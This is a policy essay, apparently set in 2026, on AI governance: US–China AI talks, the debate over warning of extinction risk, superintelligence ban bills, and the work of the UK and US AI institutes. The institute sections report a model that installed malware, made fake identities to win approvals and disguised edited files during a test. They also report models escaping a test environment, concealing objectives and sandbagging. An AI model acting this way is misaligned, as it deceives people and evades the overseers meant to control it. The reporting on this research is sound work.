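A hotline is also useless if one side refuses to answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

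### The US–China talks

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on the dangers of AI. Their governments were still competing over the technology, so the talks provided a test of both arguments. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a danger that threatens both governments and involves no race between them. A month later, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. The Communist Party controls the outlet, so the article is better evidence of the party's position than of any harm done.

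Chinese and US officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's continued public rejection of guardrails. In China's account of the summit, as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

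At the summit, the United States and China planned regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They did not agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows their announcements side by side. The sentences are almost identical, except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", while China continued to say "artificial intelligence". The two rivals could evidently reach an agreement without a common name for its subject, which is evidence that names do not matter much in diplomacy.

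Bessent explained the purpose of the talks on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Seeing how the other tests might lead each government to lower its estimate of how fast the other is racing. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The new chip restrictions followed six days later.

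Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 20 November Trump, who had been dismissing guardrails two months earlier, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super".

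The Chinese government's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions preventing risks and keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version is broader but not entirely new. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Much also depends on what counts as human involvement, since a commander might approve each strike, or approve a whole campaign once and leave the rest to software.

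The incident channel would be easier to judge, because either government could show that it works by sending a warning. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes several specialists' views on what this would take. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions. The US centre would be an obvious choice for the American side, but Lutnick also told it to look for malicious behaviour in adversaries' models, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it about a fault in a Chinese model.

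On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By the start of December, neither government seems to have published these details, the text of the guardrails or an account of a separate November round of the dialogue.

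The record so far supports only a weaker version of the critics' argument, in which the language of rivalry limits cooperation without making it impossible. Bessent used that language throughout and still defended the talks. Both governments have made promises that require little of them, such as talking and keeping humans in charge, but neither has publicly accepted a limit that would slow its own developers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He blamed the close competition, in which China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, gentler language would not have achieved much more.

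Burnham now hopes to persuade the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a wider AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. He would need American and Chinese consent, and will probably begin with private talks after he takes over the group's presidency from Trump in Miami in mid-December.

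## The case for speaking plainly about extinction and loss of control

According to the argument from survival, people should describe their fears in words that governments already accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, think this advice has probably done harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what goals a system will end up with. If its goals are incompatible with human survival and it is far more capable than people, they will be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the race to build such a system.

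Most researchers are less certain. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. But the argument for plain speech doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction also has to decide whether to tell a minister so or talk about cyberattacks instead.

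### What a mild bill implies

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that opponents said would let China take the lead. He advised the drafters, some of whom were his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares recalls in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that one drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, while he thought it had been too timid. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, and asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose that. A legislator who notices the mismatch may decide that the danger is small or that the sponsors actually want something else.

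Soares understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He admits that he and his friend each took the same events as support for what they already believed. Newsom's veto message gives little support to either of them, because he mainly objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and ignored how people would use them.

The argument is stronger on remedies. An official who fears that a terrorist will use a chatbot will want companies to filter its answers, check who is using it and guard the model's weights. A company can do all of that and still build a far more capable model the following year. If the more capable model is the danger, the official has to ask whether anyone should build it. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares accepts that the remedies overlap a little, but he thinks it extremely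 unlikely that governments will arrive by accident at an adequate response to superintelligence while they are thinking about something else.

### The answer "build it first"

Suppose an adviser tells a senator that a hostile country could use advanced AI to shut down American power stations. The senator may well conclude that America should build the most advanced AI first. Suppose the adviser instead says that nobody, including the people who build it, knows how to control a superintelligence. In that case, building it first would only make the disaster happen sooner. In the game between two states, this second warning raises *L*, the expected loss from racing, and so favours restraint.

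Soares cites remarks by two politicians as evidence that the softer message wasn't working. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put America behind China, and Vance said that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares concludes that both saw AI as an ordinary industry. But neither politician was replying to someone who had described AI as an enemy's weapon, so their remarks hardly show that this description starts races.

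Another of Soares's examples weakens his case. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligence, when an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." So a plain question about loss of control also got an answer about China. Soares was encouraged because he thought Vance was engaging with the real problem, while some of Soares's friends thought Vance was set on racing.

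Vance's answer suggests that frightening one government isn't enough, because it also needs some assurance that its rivals would stop. Campaigners recognise this, and ControlAI, a non-profit that opposes superintelligence, has persuaded Canadian MPs and senators to sign a statement calling for a "trust but verify" international ban on the technology, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

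### Private fears and public arguments

Soares also argues that people can tell when an expert is holding something back. Someone who talks about deepfakes while privately fearing extinction will make arguments that seem slightly "off", because the speaker knows why deepfakes matter less. Listeners then conclude that the speaker is confused or not quite honest.

He describes a dinner where worried guests would say nothing bolder to an elected official than that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, and that this might start in as little as three years.

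This criticism applies only to people who are hiding a belief. A biologist who considers engineered pathogens the greatest danger is being honest when she talks about them, and it isn't dishonest to begin with what the listener cares about. An adviser who signs a public warning about extinction but mentions only fraud when meeting a minister is more open to the criticism.

Soares's best evidence that officials will listen is the response to requests for endorsements of the book. Of seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they lacked time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote in 2025, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. They evidently thought speaking plainly was risky, though Soares thinks people exaggerate that risk.

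### Signatures in Parliament

ControlAI has tried speaking plainly to more legislators than anyone else in these debates. Its staff began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts, and told them about the danger "without mincing words" (Andrea 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 British signatories to its statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI without having supported it beforehand went on to sign.

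Two members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and they declare this conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and find that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its staff of about three full-time advisers. This is good evidence that a campaign can speak plainly and still recruit parliamentarians, but it doesn't show that a softer message would have recruited fewer, because nobody ran the same campaign with one. Experiments on extinction messages, discussed later, test the wording more directly.

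The statement is also milder than the briefings. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction, but the danger they assert themselves is that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. Labour made that promise in its manifesto, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out, so a Labour MP could sign without asking for anything new.

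The most successful campaign for plain speech therefore uses the language of security too, and its supporters seem comfortable with this. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote in PoliticsHome that it was time to treat superintelligence as "the national security threat that it is". He also wanted AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20. Sobel and Soares would agree about the danger, and Sobel describes it using "security", the word in the UK institute's name.

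### Bills to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, with signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Within a year, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills for a ban.

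Sobel introduced the British bill to ban superintelligent AI in September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which adds that such private members' bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

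Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced his bill on 23 September, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. The ban, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would cover AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

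Sanders and Casar would also pause work on less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The pause would generally apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would stop nearly all frontier development. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

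| Proposal, 2026 | Main measure | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban on development and use | Sobel (Labour) |
| Amendment NC12 to a cyber security bill (UK) | Power to shut down data centres or models in an emergency | Sobel and MPs from three parties |
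| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Power to order companies to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous models | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Voluntary standards for deploying AI agents | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) |

The American proposals with Republican sponsors are the narrower ones. Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator lgonza found who had signed a public statement on AI and extinction before ControlAI's campaign began, but in July 2026 he chose to propose an off switch that a Republican could support. Speaking plainly about extinction may not deserve all the credit for these proposals, since Lieu's bill followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment (Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

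None of the three American bills had become law by the start of December. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would reintroduce the ban in January. He will have to explain what he wants to ban, since Trump has told federal agencies to call every kind of AI "Super Intelligence".

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Staff at AI companies used equally blunt language in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models low, however, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Employees also called for slower development in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

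In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By December Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened its safety measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

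Anthropic used the same language with investors. Reporters who saw a leaked draft of its share prospectus in September said it mentioned existential risks to humanity, and the public version of 26 October does too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) both quote its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

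Critics can dismiss a warning like this as advertising, because it implies that the product is immensely powerful. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talk of existential risk had long helped Anthropic stand out as the careful company. It adds that a prospectus is different, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there. This makes the warning somewhat more credible, but companies also list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. The phrase therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought extinction worth disclosing, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

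Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). They may not have believed the prospectus's warning, but even an investor who did would have had little reason to pay less, because all other shares would also be worthless after human extinction.

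The companies have adopted the campaigners' description of the danger but not their remedy. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has described raising limits on AI's capabilities gradually as safety methods improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban.

### The case for gradual and tailored messages

Amodei had argued for restraint in language earlier in the year in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asks people to "avoid doomerism". By this he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risks. He thought sensational voices had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024 and that a backlash was bound to follow.

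Amodei and Soares agree more about how to discuss the risk than it seems. Soares says the "cowardice" he complains of is about what people say, and he accepts that an arrogant or overconfident tone can put people off. Both could approve of someone calmly telling a minister that AI might kill everyone, which is more or less what Hubinger told the press. They disagree more about what should be done, since Amodei runs a company that builds frontier AI and Soares wants nobody to build a superintelligence.

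The drafter of SB 1047 has a better case for gradual messages than Soares allowed. In September 2025, a few months after Soares published his essay, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developers' control. By asking for less, its sponsors got a law that addresses loss of control. Soares could answer that publishing a plan doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. SB 53's success depends on whether states can tighten such laws before they need stronger ones, and Soares doubts there is time.

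The drafter, a friend of Soares, had also begun to reconsider. After seeing the endorsements for the book, the friend told Soares they were slightly better than expected, but warned that courage might have worked in 2025 but failed in 2023. A speaker can also tailor the introduction and keep the alarming part, as the advocates who spent months meeting Republicans did.

Warnings that include dates carry a further risk. Sacks used forecasts of a rapid take-off that had not come true to dismiss the fears of 2025 altogether. In December, Sanders cited researchers on possible extinction within years, and his opponents could use those warnings the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this risk by saying what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, without predicting when. The passage of time can't disprove that claim, but a legislator who accepts it can still decide that another bill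 is more urgent.

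## Did the institutes' work survive the change of name?

Soares doubts that softer words help, but those who welcomed the institutes' new names hoped they would let the work continue. By the start of December 2026, the UK institute had used its new name for almost 22 months and the US centre had gone 18 months without "safety" in its name, long enough to compare what each did before and after the change.

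The UK institute grew and kept studying loss of control. The US centre kept testing models, but it lost two directors between April and July 2026 and had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about those models.

| | UK institute before February 2025 | UK institute since | US centre before June 2025 | US centre since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million to start the Taskforce (2023) | About £66 million a year (September 2026), with £120 million more announced (October 2026) | Up to $10 million (2024) | About $15 million (2026) |
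| Staff | Over 30 technical staff (May 2024) | Over 100 technical staff (March 2026) | Unclear | Less than a third of the UK institute's (July 2026) |
| Research | Misuse, safeguards, social harms, loss of control (2023) | The same, but without bias (2025–26) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, autonomy (October 2024) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models, standards for agents (2025–26) |
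| Access to models | Voluntary (2023) | Voluntary agreements with the main developers, interrupted in autumn 2026 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added (May 2026) |
| Leadership | Ian Hogarth, chair, and Oliver Ilott, director (2024) | Adam Beaumont (from September 2025), then Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (by November 2026) | Elizabeth Kelly (until February 2025) | Collin Burns (April 2026), Chris Fall (April to July 2026), then Arvind Raman, acting |
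| Influence | Published tests, but no say over releases (May 2024) | A letter that helped to change the prime minister's priorities (November 2026) | Main federal contact for AI companies (October 2024) | Small part in the restrictions on Anthropic's models (June 2026) |

### Research on models that disobey

Nobody seriously expected the institutes to stop testing for weapons and hacking, so the better sign is whether staff still study models that disobey.

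The UK institute committed itself to that work within three months of Kyle's speech. According to the trade association techUK (2025), the institute's research agenda of 6 May 2025 covers priority risks, better evaluation methods, and "AI alignment and control". Control research looks for ways to limit the damage if a model isn't aligned. The government presented the whole agenda as tackling the hardest technical problems in "AI security", so its officials now counted safety in the narrow sense as a kind of security.

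The institute also pays other people to do this research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grants programme that began with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. OpenAI and Microsoft later joined, and by February 2026 the fund had reached about £27 million. Its first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries. The institute probably would not have done this if it wanted to drop the subject quietly. However, some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests, which is awkward for a body that governments value for its independence.

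Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's director in September 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) lists exercises with national security partners and a test with the security firm Grey Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. He also lists a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and experiments in detecting "sandbagging", when a model performs worse in a test than it could. A new partnership with Google DeepMind covers chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, in the hope of catching a bad plan early.

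Kyle promised in the UK government's press release that the institute's work "won't change". Beaumont later wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Both statements can be true, because dropping bias as a topic narrowed the institute's remit more than it narrowed the work.

The more conventional work continued too, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of it. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the main results. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, compared with under 9% in 2023. Over the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40%. Testers found a general way around the safeguards of every system they tested,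 though this took several hours with one model, compared with minutes for the previous generation.

By the following spring some of these figures were out of date. The institute estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. In the institute's tests of May 2024, models had struggled with exercises written for university students.

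The results most relevant to loss of control came in the summer of 2026. In one test, Mythos tried to install malicious software, created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless, all without being specifically told to. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, and that the institute said it had never seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

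This result shows that the institute was still looking for such behaviour. Testers often remove restrictions that a public version of a model would have, so the result isn't a measure of how often an ordinary customer would encounter the behaviour.

### What the money amounts to

The UK institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026. The £240 million presumably covers several years, since it is more than three and a half times the annual budget.

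The UK institute's £66 million, about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates, is roughly six times the US centre's $15 million for 2026. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the loan is split across two years.

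Other reports make the gap look wider. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The difference comes mostly from the loan, without which the centre has $10 million and the British budget is nearly nine times as large at October rates.

On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* doesn't give a period for the spending. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 45%, while spending it all in one year would nearly triple that year's budget. The government also promised £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

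The £240 million is weak evidence that the new name attracted funding, although supporters of the renaming could point out that both came in the same year. The Taskforce had received its £100 million in 2023, when everyone involved was talking about safety, and the October money followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Ministers had plenty of reasons other than the name to pay for more testing.

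The institute's staff has also grown. DSIT (2026), the department's annual report, counts more than 100 technical staff and more than 30 models tested. It describes the institute as the world's leading government capability for "AI safety and security research", so the department still uses both words for the institute's work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026 carried by the Indian Express, gives a total of roughly 100 employees, so one of the two counts may leave some people out.

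Nobody seems to have published a headcount for the US centre, but Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. If the British total is about 100, the US centre has at most 33 people. If the 100 includes only technical staff, the centre may have somewhat more.

### Expertise without powers

The UK institute grew but gained no power over the companies. Writing in October for The House, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. She described the institute as being in a delicate position as it kept Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China.

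The next month, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answered part of her question. It praised the institute's expertise but found that its work depends on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented staff. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and decides whether its models meet it. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report.

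The committee proposed that ministers decide which risks society should accept, that the institute supply the technical evidence, and that a separate regulator enforce the limits. The regulator would be able to pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service. Keeping these powers out of the institute has a practical advantage. Companies now show it unfinished models partly because it can't punish them for what it finds, and they might become more guarded if it could stop a launch.

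The committee called its proposal an AI Safety and Security Bill, using both terms. Ministers have been much more cautious. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary", but that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his announcement.

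Voluntary access also depends on the American government, which that autumn asked companies to temporarily withhold new models from the British testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" but argue that it should prepare for a future with less privileged access. They suggest, among other things, that it help build a British AI testing industry. The institute would have a starting point in Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which other national institutes and independent evaluators already use.

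The two writers accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit beyond security research. The name "AI Security Institute" would not prevent such a decision, but a director who wanted staff to certify hospital software, for example, would have to explain how that work relates to security. The writers also warn against overstretching the technical staff, which is a good reason not to widen the remit very far.

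The institute's influence within government is easier to see than its influence over companies. When Transformer compared the two bodies in July 2026, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her colleagues were contributing their findings to existing regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre.

At the end of November the institute's new directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. He endorsed the warning before a committee of MPs and asked the institute to publish the letter. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities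 could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* includes these passages.

Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. When he took office in July, four months earlier, Burnham had treated AI as largely peripheral. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised".

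One weakness of the argument that the work survived was that an official's broad definition of "security" might not outlast the official. In Britain the definition has lasted so far. Kyle is no longer technology secretary, Burnham has replaced the prime minister Kyle served, and the institute has changed directors at least twice, but its most prominent piece of advice was still about systems that people might fail to control.

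### Testing at the US centre

When Lutnick announced the American institute's new name, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's main role would stay "more or less the same". This was a good prediction for testing. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. That month it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as it had since the Biden administration.

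The Commerce Department then removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explaining why. The removal doesn't seem to have ended the agreements. In August, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still listed all five companies as working with the centre.

The centre also took on work that fits its newer name. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to help companies agree on how AI agents should identify themselves, work with other software and act securely for the people who use them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a flight or changing a company's code. A bank that receives a transfer request from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is and whether the owner allowed the transfer.

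Standards like these are useful for safety as well as commerce. A rule that an agent may open only the files it needs would limit the damage if a hacker took over the agent or if it misbehaved on its own. But a standard can't show why an agent misbehaved, and the centre's standards are voluntary, so companies can ignore them.

It is harder to establish whether the American centre kept studying disobedient models for their own sake. One encouraging sign is that Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July, more than a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name. But a job title is weak evidence of what the centre works on, and in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

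Transformer also points out that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and the related model Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none from the American centre. This may reflect the difference in staff, or the centre may report its findings privately. The centre had found flaws before. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with discovering two in ChatGPT Agent.

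### Directors who did not stay

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House had him removed four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration.

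His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST. The centre still had no permanent leader when the Associated Press reported on it in November.

The UK institute has also had several directors, so turnover alone isn't proof of trouble. Burns's case is different because of the reason behind it. Only a few companies have built frontier models, and most people who know how to test one have probably worked for one of those companies. If a quarrel with a company can disqualify its former staff, the government has fewer experts to choose from, and those it hires have reason to worry that a later quarrel will disqualify them too.

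This is a problem for the argument from survival. The new name was supposed to reassure the administration that the centre was on its side. The administration had chosen the name itself, yet ten months later it still didn't trust Burns, whom its own Commerce Department had picked as director. His critics objected to his former employer, and renaming the centre could not have changed that objection.

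### The June restrictions

The centre's influence faced a harder test in June 2026, when the Commerce Department temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government had created the centre to answer questions about what such models could do.

According to Transformer, the centre was only peripherally involved. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model, and his staff appear to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people the president listened to. They included Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the controls.

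Lutnick had called the centre "industry's primary point of contact" with the federal government. But during the most serious dispute between the government and an AI company, the officials with influence were Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Wiles, the chief of staff, who later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Politicians arguably should make such decisions. A tester can report that a model finds a certain number of software flaws, but someone accountable to voters should decide whether that justifies keeping a product from customers. The British committee proposed much the same separation. Supporters of the centre should worry instead that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the people who decided. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't know what Fall told ministers in private, so the centre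 may have had somewhat more influence than it appears.

The Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, attributes the restrictions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's models. If that was the main cause, even an excellent technical report might not have changed the outcome.

### Closer to the White House

By the autumn the White House was taking more direct charge. The three senior officials it planned to move there would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to an October article in The Information, a technology news site. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, CNA reports, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

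The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two reports differ in some details, but they come from different news organisations with apparently different sources, so the general picture is fairly credible.

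Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to Trump. Both could happen. In June the centre had technical knowledge but was left out of the discussions, which officials who work for Kratsios may be able to join. They may also find it harder to tell their new employers something unwelcome, particularly when the president's position is that America must win.

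### The AI Security and Innovation Act

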